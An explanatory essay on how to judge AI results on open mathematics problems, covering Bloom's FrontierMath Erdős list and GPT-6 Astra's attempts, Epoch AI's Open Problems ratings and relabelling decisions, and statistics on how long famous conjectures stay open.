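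By August, Tao had written up his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), which lists other things that announcements often leave out: the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Each could make one problem look easier than another. For example, if a press release omits the number of attempts, a problem solved on the fortieth try looks the same as one solved on the first.

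Human help can be as small as a change in wording. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they mentioned that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. They ran no controlled comparison, but if they are right, a sweep that describes every problem as open will underestimate what the model can do.

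Companies seldom disclose enough to correct for any of this. The unit distance result came from testing a model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about such experiments. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that, after OpenAI announced ten further results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried "other major problems without success", and added that it had not spent much on each.

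### Bloom's 68 conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős fixed the list, the budget and the rules in advance to avoid these issues. Bloom had criticized using his catalogue as a benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and how much people had worked on them. For the new benchmark, he went through the 652 open problems and chose those that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it. He set no target for the number of problems and no upper limit on their difficulty.

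He ended up with 68 conjectures from 65 problems, about a tenth of the open ones. Where a problem contained several possible questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. He also tried to make the problems independent, so that solving one would not immediately settle another. The exception is a question about colouring the plane. Its answer, if it has a definite one, must be 5, 6 or 7, and each value appears as a separate conjecture.

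Bloom admits that his choice of problems is personal and favours his own interests. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Although Bloom would find it surprising, a single new insight could conceivably settle all seven, which would raise the success rate by ten percentage points.

He also estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before August, so he expected success to be possible but rare. He wrote that any solution would "with high probability" contain important new ideas.

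Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, disproving problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. The other four models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) resolved none. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was therefore 3%, but with so few successes the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

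The budget was only approximate because OpenAI had not published Astra's prices. The software charged Astra at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half the real ones, so its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that cost less than $300 at the real prices. This excluded a disproof of problem 1, which had cost $405. With a limit of $500, the same run would have scored three.

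### Repeated attempts

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the agent. These brought the total to five conjectures. The table includes the successes from the benchmark run.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
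| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra attempted 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and resolved none. It therefore solves some problems on Bloom's list every time and apparently never solves many others, a large spread for a set that an expert had put in one category. Some of the failures could be bad luck, because Astra can easily fail a few times in a row on a problem it solves one time in three.

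The cost of a single success is also an unreliable measure of difficulty. Astra's most expensive disproof of problem 74 cost nearly six times as much as its cheapest. Failed attempts cost money too, so the whole search was far more expensive than the table shows. All the attempts together took over $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 per conjecture resolved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

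### Problem 1: a conjecture from 1931

Erdős was 18 when he posed what he called "perhaps my first serious problem". It is probably the oldest of his problems that was still open in 2026. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The question is how small N can be when n is large. For n = 4, the set {1, 2, 4, 8} works because its subsets produce every sum from 0 to 15 exactly once. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8.

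Powers of 2 give N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half of 2ⁿ. A simple count shows that N can't be too much smaller. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and their sums are whole numbers from 0 to at most nN. If all the sums are different, then

nN + 1 ≥ 2ⁿ,

so N must be at least roughly 2ⁿ/n. Erdős and Leo Moser improved this bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/√n. From the other side, Tom Bohman found sets with N ≤ 0.22002 × 2ⁿ in 1998. Erdős conjectured that such improvements must stop somewhere, meaning that there is a fixed positive number c for which N is always at least c × 2ⁿ.

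Astra showed that there is no such c. For any positive ε, however small, there are sets of this kind, with n as large as you like, for which N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ. The proof constructs larger and larger square tables of fractions whose determinants approach zero, then turns them into sets with distinct subset sums. It doesn't establish how large n has to be for a given ε, but Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would probably do so. The two successful attempts seem to have produced essentially the same argument.

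A forecaster relying on age or past effort would have ranked this problem among the least likely for AI to solve. It was 95 years old, and mathematicians had published upper and lower bounds on it. They may have spent some of that effort trying to prove something false. Expectations were also wrong for problem 74, where Erdős and two co-authors had suspected the opposite of what Astra proved.

### The Erdős–Sós conjecture: a short proof that people had missed

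Problem 548 is about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of the pairs. A tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, provided n is at least k. For k = 3, the only tree is a path of two edges. A graph with more than n/2 edges must contain this path, because edges that share no vertices use up two vertices each, and there are only n vertices.

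Mathematicians had proved many special cases of the conjecture, which one collection of Erdős's graph problems called "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory". Astra proved the full conjecture by counting the same thing in two ways.

1. List the n vertices of the graph in some order and choose a later position j. Count every combination of an ordering and a position for which an edge joins the first vertex to the vertex in position j.
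2. If the graph has m edges, each edge can fill those two places in 2 ways, the remaining vertices can follow in (n − 2)! orders, and there are n − 1 choices of j. The total is 2m(n − 1)!.
3. Now take a tree T with k vertices. An argument by induction shows that the same total is at most C(T) + (k − 2)n!. Here C(T) is the number of combinations for which the first j vertices contain a copy of T with its root at the first vertex.
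4. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) = 0 and 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

T must therefore appear in any graph with more edges than that. Bloom and Adamczewski call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". People had worked on problem 548 for six decades, and Astra found the proof in only one of three attempts, so the problem was harder than the length of its proof would suggest.

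The proofs for problems 74 and 126 also use elementary methods. Bloom considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and its relation to earlier work is still unclear. It is too early to say whether Bloom was right to expect important new ideas, since a short elementary proof can contain one. The test also favoured short elementary proofs, because a long argument that depends on advanced theory takes much more work to write in Lean.

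Formalizing a proof can add enormous expense. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result that the proof relied on. Some of the failed attempts on Bloom's list may have included a correct idea that the model could not formalize for $300.

### Seventeen solved by the end of October

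By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures on the list had solutions, according to the benchmark page that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. This count includes the five from Astra and all other solutions, with or without AI involvement. Many came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

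*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had tried, or roughly 9%. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. By comparison, a quarter of Bloom's list was solved in less than three months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first describes a single model and the second everybody's combined efforts, and because Bloom's list is concentrated in number theory and combinatorics, where models have done well. Still, being on the list clearly did not guarantee that a problem would stay unsolved for long.

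OpenAI's model did not have to follow the benchmark's rules, and 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof when Leech and colleagues wrote. A better model and not having to use Lean could both have contributed to the difference from August, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

### How good was Bloom's forecast?

We would expect the low scores in August if Bloom had picked difficult problems. But to show that his judgement had predictive value, we would need to know that the models do better on the problems he left out. The earlier sweeps seem to offer a comparison, but the models did worse in those sweeps than on Bloom's selection.

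| System | Published | Attempted | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | January 2026 | 700 open problems | 0.6%, counting only new solutions |
| AlphaProof Nexus | May 2026 | 353 Lean statements | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Bloom's 68 conjectures | 3% |
| Four other models | September 2026 | Bloom's 68 conjectures | 0% |

Astra's result more likely reflects a much stronger system than the ones behind the two sweeps, although taken at face value it suggests that Bloom's selection was slightly easier than the catalogue as a whole. The budgets also differed, and Aletheia did not have to write its proofs in Lean.

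The sweeps also couldn't have solved anything on Bloom's list, because he chose only from problems still open in August. Aletheia had already attempted nearly all of them. AI and human solvers had meanwhile solved some of the easier problems, so the open problems Bloom left out were probably harder on average than the 700 Aletheia had attempted.

A somewhat better comparison uses the same models on different problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each resolved over 40% of the OEIS sample but none of Bloom's 68 problems, even though they had a larger budget for Bloom's. This is good evidence that his list is much harder than the OEIS sample. It doesn't show that he can tell hard Erdős problems from easier ones, since the models might have done equally badly on almost any selection of well-known research problems.

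The direct test would be to run GPT-6 Astra, with the same $300 limit per problem, on 68 problems drawn at random from the 587 that Bloom passed over. This would cost about $20,000, plus the work of stating many of the problems in Lean. If Astra resolved ten of them, compared with two on Bloom's list, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but resolving four would mean very little. A cheaper check would be to compare the share of the 587 solved by 29 October with the 25% for his list, although people may have tried harder on the benchmark problems.

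Either test would measure two judgements together, because Bloom selected problems for interest as well as difficulty. He would have left a dull but very hard problem among the 587, which would make his list look like a worse guide to difficulty than his opinion is.

### Erdős's prizes as an earlier rating

Erdős himself rated many of his problems by offering cash for solutions, from a token $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult. He set these sums decades before AI could attempt the problems, so they are ex-ante features. As with Bloom's list, though, each sum reflects both importance and difficulty.

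Bloom's selection only partly matches Erdős's prizes. His 68 conjectures include many with large prizes but also many with none, and he left out some open problems for which Erdős had offered large sums. Bloom may have had better information, since he could draw on decades of later work. Adamczewski and Bloom do not break down their results by prize, and there seems to be no published analysis of whether the prizes predict AI success.

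Such an analysis would need the prize, if any, for every problem in the catalogue and the result of the same model's attempt at each. It would also have to adjust for inflation, since $100 was worth more in 1960 than in 1990. Large prizes also attract solvers, who remove the easier prize problems from the list of open ones, so a $1,000 problem that is still unsolved may be harder than Erdős thought when he set the prize.

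## FrontierMath Open Problems: mathematicians' ratings made before any solution

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies the progress of AI, launched the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems in early 2026. Mathematicians proposed unsolved problems, mostly from their own research, and rated each one before any person or AI system had solved it. They rated importance and difficulty separately, whereas Erdős's prizes combined the two in a single sum of money. The pilot had 14 problems, each with a *verifier*, a program that can check a proposed answer even though nobody yet knows a correct one. For example, if a problem asks for a polynomial with a certain property, the verifier tests whether the submitted polynomial has it.

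### What the contributors wrote down

The form asked for:

- the number of mathematicians highly familiar with the problem, and the number who had seriously tried to solve it;
- the time that the mathematician best able to solve it would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of success;
- the notability of a solution, the kind of journal that would publish it, and the chance that it would lead to more interesting mathematics;
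- the probability that the problem was solvable as stated.

The number of mathematicians who have seriously attempted a problem measures prior human scrutiny more directly than the citation counts for the OEIS conjectures, because a specialist may know about colleagues' unpublished failures. In the pilot, the answers ranged from 2–4 mathematicians to 50–100. But this number doesn't reflect how long each mathematician worked on the problem, which could be a month or ten years.

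The contributors' time guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. They warned that these might be mere noise, but Epoch AI thinks such a wide range carries at least a little information. That seems right for the extremes. Three years is about 40 times as long as four weeks, so a contributor could be wrong by a factor of ten about one of two such problems and still rank them correctly. Neighbouring answers, such as 1–3 months and 3–12 months, are much less informative. Researchers can't check any of these guesses against a recorded time, as they can for software tasks that people have completed.

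### Four tiers of notability

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers:

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It connects to broader questions, but no large research program treats it as a priority. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were of this standard, but few people outside the subfield would pay attention. |
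| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it. It could be among the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

The upper three tiers describe only who would care about a solution. The lowest tier also sets a minimum for a problem's age and the past effort spent on it, but has no upper limit on difficulty.

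One problem in the lowest tier concerns *books*, which are sets of triangles, called pages, that all share one edge. For a given n, the task is to draw 4n − 2 points and join some of the pairs so that the lines contain no book of n − 1 pages and the missing lines contain no book of n pages. For n = 2, one solution is to split six points into two groups of three and join every pair of points from different groups. The lines contain no triangle, which would be a one-page book. The missing lines form two triangles that share no edge, so they contain no two-page book.

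Mathematicians could already do this for every n up to 21 and for infinitely many larger values, but a full solution requires a method that works for all n. According to Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers*, researchers using AI have since covered every n up to 56 and found more infinite families. The full problem was still unsolved in September 2026. By then, AI had completely solved another problem from the lowest tier and one from the tier above, so problems with the same notability can differ in difficulty.

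### The hypergraph problem

Will Brian, a mathematician at UNC Charlotte, contributed the lowest-tier problem that AI solved, a conjecture from a 2019 paper he wrote with Paul Larson. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the two could not prove it then or in several later attempts.

A *hypergraph* is a set of points together with some groups of those points. For any selection of groups, you can count the points that lie in exactly one selected group. The problem is to find how many points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to at least one group and this count never exceeds n. For n = 2, three points are possible, with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Selecting either group alone gives a count of 2. Selecting both also gives 2, because point 2 lies in both groups and isn't counted.

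Mathematicians already had a construction with k(n) points. A single point is the starting case, so k(1) is 1. For any larger n, split n into two whole numbers a and b that are as equal as possible, with a no larger than b. Then

k(n) = a + k(a) + k(b).

The formula gives 3 points for n = 2, 8 for n = 4 and 43 for n = 15. The task was to write a program that beats k(n) by a constant factor and already beats it at n = 15, which requires at least 44 points.

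An archived copy of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* preserves Brian's ratings. He thought that about 10 mathematicians knew the problem well and that 5–10 had seriously tried to solve it. He estimated that an expert would need 1–3 months. He expected a standard specialty journal to publish a solution, and he put the probability that the problem was solvable at 95–99%.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had also worked on the Erdős problems, obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it. He had wondered whether that approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. Epoch AI then gave six other models four attempts each:

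| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 |

Four attempts provide little evidence about any single model, since one that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all four 32% of the time. But together the first three models succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts, and the other three in none. If all six were equally good, the first three would get all five successes by chance only about 2% of the time. Models therefore probably became able to solve the problem between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Brian's ratings stayed the same. Ratings like his might help rank problems, but we can't use them to predict which model will solve one first.

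Epoch AI noted that Brian's plan to publish the solution matched his prediction. This is weak confirmation, since the same person made the forecast and judged the outcome. His guess that a human expert would need 1–3 months remains untested, because no human expert solved the problem.

### Changing the rating after the solution

On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark because it was not notable enough. In the current version of *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, it maintains that this was true regardless of what the AI solution contained. The decision is defensible because Epoch AI now requires problems in the lowest tier to be at least ten years old, and Brian's dates from 2019. Contributors rated notability in the pilot, but an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed the problems for the expanded benchmark.

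Still, Epoch AI made this decision when it already knew that AI could solve the problem. According to its change log, it had removed another problem in March after concluding that no solution would be publishable in its own right, and that problem also has an AI-generated solution. If AI solves the least notable problems first and Epoch AI then removes them, the remaining list will show fewer AI successes in the lowest tier than there were. A fair test of the ratings would have to include every problem from the original list, with its original rating.

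Epoch AI tried to limit this danger by choosing the lower tier when several seemed plausible, because it did not want to downgrade a problem after someone solved it. It also made it harder to invent an excuse afterwards by publishing, at launch, a list of reasons a solution might be less impressive than it looked, such as an overlooked earlier result or a huge conventional computer search.

Mathematicians may also be tempted to revise their judgments of difficulty after seeing a solution. Thomas Bloom, who chose the 68 Erdős conjectures and sits on the editorial board, recalls in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty and realized it only when someone found a simple proof. He adds that he may have to revise his view of some benchmark problems if their solutions are simpler than expected. That would be reasonable, but the revised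 view would be an ex-post feature.

### The 2-adic Galois group: a messy answer

David Roe's problem came with an explicit guess that AI might do well on it. It concerns Galois groups, which describe how the roots of a polynomial can be rearranged. For example, the polynomial (x² − 2)(x² − 3) has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Swapping √2 with −√2 preserves every equation with rational coefficients that the roots satisfy, but swapping √2 with √3 doesn't, because it turns (√2)² = 2 into (√3)² = 2, which is false. The rearrangements that preserve all these equations form the polynomial's Galois group.

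The *absolute* Galois group of a number system combines the Galois groups of all polynomials over that system. Roe asked for a description of this group for the 2-adic numbers, where two numbers are close if a high power of 2 divides their difference. For example, 1 and 1025 are close because they differ by 2¹⁰.

The description has to be a *presentation*, which lists a few basic moves and the rules they obey. For the symmetries of a square, for example, the moves can be a quarter turn r and a flip s, with the rules r⁴ = 1, s² = 1 and srs = r⁻¹. These moves and rules determine all eight symmetries. Mathematicians already had a presentation for the p-adic numbers for every odd prime p, but not for p = 2.

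Roe explained his assessment in Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, a note written before the problem was solved. The last major work on presentations of such groups dates from the 1980s, and he believed the main obstacle was that "the answer is likely to be messy". He did not expect the problem to need major new concepts and hoped this would make it a good target for AI.

He was right. On 9 June 2026, Roe obtained an answer from Claude Fable 5 that the verifier accepted. Two weeks later, David Turturean got another from GPT-5.5 Pro, using software he had designed to run the model. The verifier tests an answer with a fixed collection of finite groups, which gives strong evidence but not a proof, so Roe and Turturean then worked with GPT-5.5 Pro on a full proof. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2* now lists the problem as solved by AI.

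Roe's reasoning suggests that how tedious the work is likely to be, which can be judged before a solution is known, also matters. The form has no direct question about this. A messy calculation can put people off for decades even when they already have the ideas it requires, but tedium won't stop a model. This problem may have stayed open partly because few people wanted to work on it, which qualifies a remark by Dan Romik, another member of the editorial board, that a problem's open status is a strong and honest signal of its difficulty.

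But one correct guess doesn't show that mathematicians can recognize problems that suit AI. To test that, we would need every contributor to give a probability of AI success in advance, including for the problems that AI then fails to solve.

### M23: rated by staff, solved by people working with AI

The *inverse* Galois problem is to find a polynomial with a given Galois group. Epoch AI included this problem for the Mathieu group M23, which contains only 10,200,960 of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² possible rearrangements of 23 objects. The polynomial's 23 roots therefore have to satisfy very restrictive relations.

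M23 is one of the 26 *sporadic* groups, which are building blocks of group theory that belong to no infinite family. Mathematicians found suitable polynomials for the other 25 between 1984 and 1989, according to *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* by Huang, Jackson and colleagues. In August 2026, Huang, Jackson and colleagues found an explicit polynomial of degree 23 for M23. To find it, they first used a numerical algorithm to help construct a family of polynomials that depends on a parameter.

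Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* preserves the advance ratings made by Epoch AI's own staff. They estimated that about 100 mathematicians knew the problem well but that only 5–10 had seriously tried it. They guessed that an expert would need 3–12 months. That guess assumes that the best-placed person works on the problem full time, and perhaps nobody did, so it is consistent with the problem staying open for more than three decades after the 25th group was settled.

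Deciding whether to count the solution as an AI success was harder. One of the mathematicians said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Another credited the human collaborators with some of the most important decisions. At the time, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI, so on 11 August it marked M23 as solved by humans.

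On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It relabelled several problems and recommended counting them as AI solutions when an analysis must choose between human and AI. Success rates calculated before and after that date could therefore differ even if nobody solved anything in between.

### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

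A day after its decision on M23, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with solving another problem, which asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 2 can have the rows (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), which agree in the first position and differ in the second.

Mathematicians conjecture that such a matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. Several recipes produce infinitely many of them, including these, which *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (2026) uses:

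1. If q is a power of a prime and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, there is a matrix of order q + 1.
2. If q is a power of a prime and leaves remainder 1, there is a matrix of order 2(q + 1).
3. Two known matrices can be combined into one whose order is the product of theirs.

None of these works for 668. The first would need q = 667, which is 23 × 29. The second would need q = 333, which is 9 × 37. The third would need two smaller orders that multiply to 668, but the only candidates are 2 × 334 and 4 × 167, and neither 334 nor 167 is divisible by 4. Other constructions had produced matrices for most of the remaining orders. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* lists only four orders up to 1208 for which no matrix was known, and 668 was the smallest.

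Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the order-668 matrix on X in August. He credited two colleagues and Claude, and announced matrices for all the other gaps up to 2000. A short program can easily check the order-668 matrix by comparing all 222,778 pairs of its rows. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) describes doing this on a phone, but criticizes the announcement for not explaining how the team found the matrix.

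Without an explanation, it is hard to tell from the matrix how difficult the problem was. Solving it could have taken a new idea, or a known method and a very large amount of computing. The lack of an explanation also made it harder to assign credit, because Epoch AI relies heavily on what solvers say about their own work. The M23 team described the human contributions, and its result was labeled "solved by humans". The Hadamard team had published no such account, and its result was labeled "solved by AI", subject to revision. These labels may reflect how much each team disclosed as well as what the AI did.

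### The ratings beside the outcomes

The table brings together the four solutions described above. Dashes mark missing ratings.

| Problem | Tier | Know it well | Seriously tried | Expert time | Solvable | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergraphs | Moderately interesting | About 10 | 5–10 | 1–3 months | 95–99% | AI |
| 2-adic Galois group | Solid result | – | – | – | – | AI |
| M23 | Major advance | About 100 | 5–10 | 3–12 months | 95–99% | Humans (August label) |
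| Hadamard, order 668 | – | – | – | – | – | AI (provisional) |

The full list of solved problems is probably longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted three AI solutions by 31 July, before anyone had announced solutions to the M23 or Hadamard matrix problems. The September relabelling may have added others. Newer versions of the problem pages give the tier but omit the rest of the form, so the comparison is harder to extend.

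Of the two problems with full ratings, the one with the shorter time estimate was solved first, but chance alone would produce that order half the time. For both problems, 5–10 people had seriously tried to find a solution, although the problems are two tiers apart. 5–10 people may also have tried most of the unsolved problems, in which case the number would not help predict which problems get solved.

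Comparing solved problems with unsolved ones would require a full record of failures, and Epoch AI stopped displaying failed AI attempts on 27 June. Epoch normally runs each model four times on every problem, but outsiders choose which problems to work on and how hard to try. A problem that dozens of outsiders attempt is more likely to be solved than an equally difficult one that no outsider attempts.

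### Problems that may have no solution

Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable as stated, which would be 5 to 20 of the 50 in the expanded benchmark. Failures on those problems would be uninformative even if Epoch AI published them all.

Epoch AI excluded problems that mathematicians believe have no solution, such as finding an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. In the pilot, it aimed for problems that the contributor thought at least 80% likely to be solvable, though contributors were often very unsure when their estimate fell between 50% and 80%. But it accepted important problems on which mathematicians have no consensus, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which concerns whether certain shapes are spheres.

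One group of problems can look harder than another because fewer of its problems are solvable, even if the solvable ones are no more difficult. Suppose a model can solve half of the solvable problems in each of two groups. If 95% of the first group and 60% of the second are solvable, its success rates will be about 48% and 30%. The contributors' estimates of solvability could help to correct for this if they are accurate and nobody changes them after seeing the models fail. In September, Epoch AI removed a problem about Littlewood–Richardson coefficients, numbers that arise in algebra, because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. Removing the problem may spare people a pointless search, but it also removes a failure from the record.

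### A benchmark of things to construct

Every problem on the list asks for something that a computer can check, usually a specific object or an algorithm that produces one. This requirement excludes most questions about whether a statement holds in every case and favours combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at this kind of problem. Romik expected AI breakthroughs over the following year to be mostly short proofs, counterexamples and rare objects.

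Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples, and that most of the rest settled general statements. Even if the contributors' ratings predicted success at constructing objects, someone would still have to test whether they predict success at general proofs.

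## Famous old conjectures: what a problem's age does and does not show

In 2026 AI settled several conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for generations. The oldest, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859. How surprising this is depends partly on whether problems become less likely to be solved as they age. Two studies examined this question before AI could attempt such problems.

### How long famous conjectures used to stay open

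In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that the P versus NP problem had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They based the estimate on how long 18 other problems had taken to solve. Using only solved problems makes the typical wait look too short. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, had been open for 151 years by then, but it didn't count because nobody had solved it.

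Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, included unsolved problems. They took Wikipedia's list of conjectures and found the necessary dates for 144 of them. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 and 84 were still open. The simplest curve that fitted the data had a constant rate of 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years. The share of conjectures still open after t years is then

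S(t) = e^(−0.01t).

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a similar study by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and used a *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which goes through the ages one by one to estimate the share still open. If 50 conjectures reach the age of 40 unsolved and mathematicians solve one of them that year, the estimated share falls by a fiftieth. An unsolved conjecture that is 60 years old counts in every step up to 60 and then drops out, so the method doesn't require guessing when it will be solved. The result closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

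The two curves differ considerably. Most of the values below follow from the fitted rates by arithmetic.

| | Hisano and Sornette | Bergal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a solution | 1% | 0.6% |
| Time until half are solved | 69 years | 117 years |
| Average wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Chance of a solution in the next 10 years | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of a solution in the next 100 years | 63% | 45% |

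### What a constant yearly chance implies

On both curves, a problem's age makes no difference to its prospects. Suppose there are 1,000 conjectures and each has a 1% chance of being solved in any year. After a century, about 366 are still open. Each still has a 1% chance of being solved in the following year, and the average wait is another 100 years.

That is hard to believe, because we expect mathematicians to solve the easy problems first. Suppose instead that 500 of the conjectures are easy, each with a 5% chance of being solved per year, and 500 are hard, each with a 0.2% chance.

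| Age | Easy ones still open | Hard ones still open | Share of open problems solved in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 500 | 500 | 2.6% |
| 50 years | 38 | 452 | 0.6% |
| 100 years | 3 | 409 | 0.2% |

Nearly all the easy problems have been solved, though no individual problem has become harder. In a mixed set like this, a problem's age would help predict its difficulty.

Several things could explain why the real data don't show this pattern. A conjecture proved within two years seldom becomes famous enough for Wikipedia, so the data may lack many of the easy ones. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. Bergal adds that people may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it.

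The number of mathematicians has also grown, which could have raised the chances of solving old problems while the sorting lowered them. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures rose by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. If the number of mathematicians grew at that rate too, about two thirds of the total years mathematicians have worked since 1859, when the Riemann hypothesis was posed, fall in the last 50 years. A famous problem posed in 1976 could therefore have had about two thirds as much exposure as the Riemann hypothesis, even though it is less than a third as old.

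144 conjectures are too few to determine the shape of the curve. Hisano and Sornette found that other distributions fitted about as well. Under one of these, a lognormal, a conjecture's yearly chance of being solved falls from about 1.1% at age 50 to 0.5% at age 300. The data are therefore compatible with a yearly chance that stays constant or one that falls moderately with age.

Even the right curve is easy to misapply. Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, which did not happen. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41% is exactly what a constant 1% rate gives for the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed. By 2012, 41 of those years had passed without a solution, and the constant rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12.

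### The famous problems that fell in 2026

| Month | Problem | Posed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | Disproved |
| July | Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | Disproved |
| August | Ten problems chosen by OpenAI | Various dates, with no progress on the main result for at least ten years | Solved |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem, with an outside force | A prize problem since 2000 | Solved |
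| November | Navier–Stokes problem, without an outside force | A prize problem since 2000 | Solved |
| November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 2009 | Proved |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved |

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, was by far the youngest of the named conjectures, but it outlasted two that were about 80 years old.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn the coordinates of one point into those of another. For example, (x, y) → (x, y + x²) is such a map, and (x, y) → (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map scales area or volume near each point, and for the first map it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

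On 19 July Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who also announced the Hadamard matrices, posted a counterexample that an AI model had found. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but that it sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said one could check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Without that story, it is hard to say why people had missed the counterexample for 87 years.

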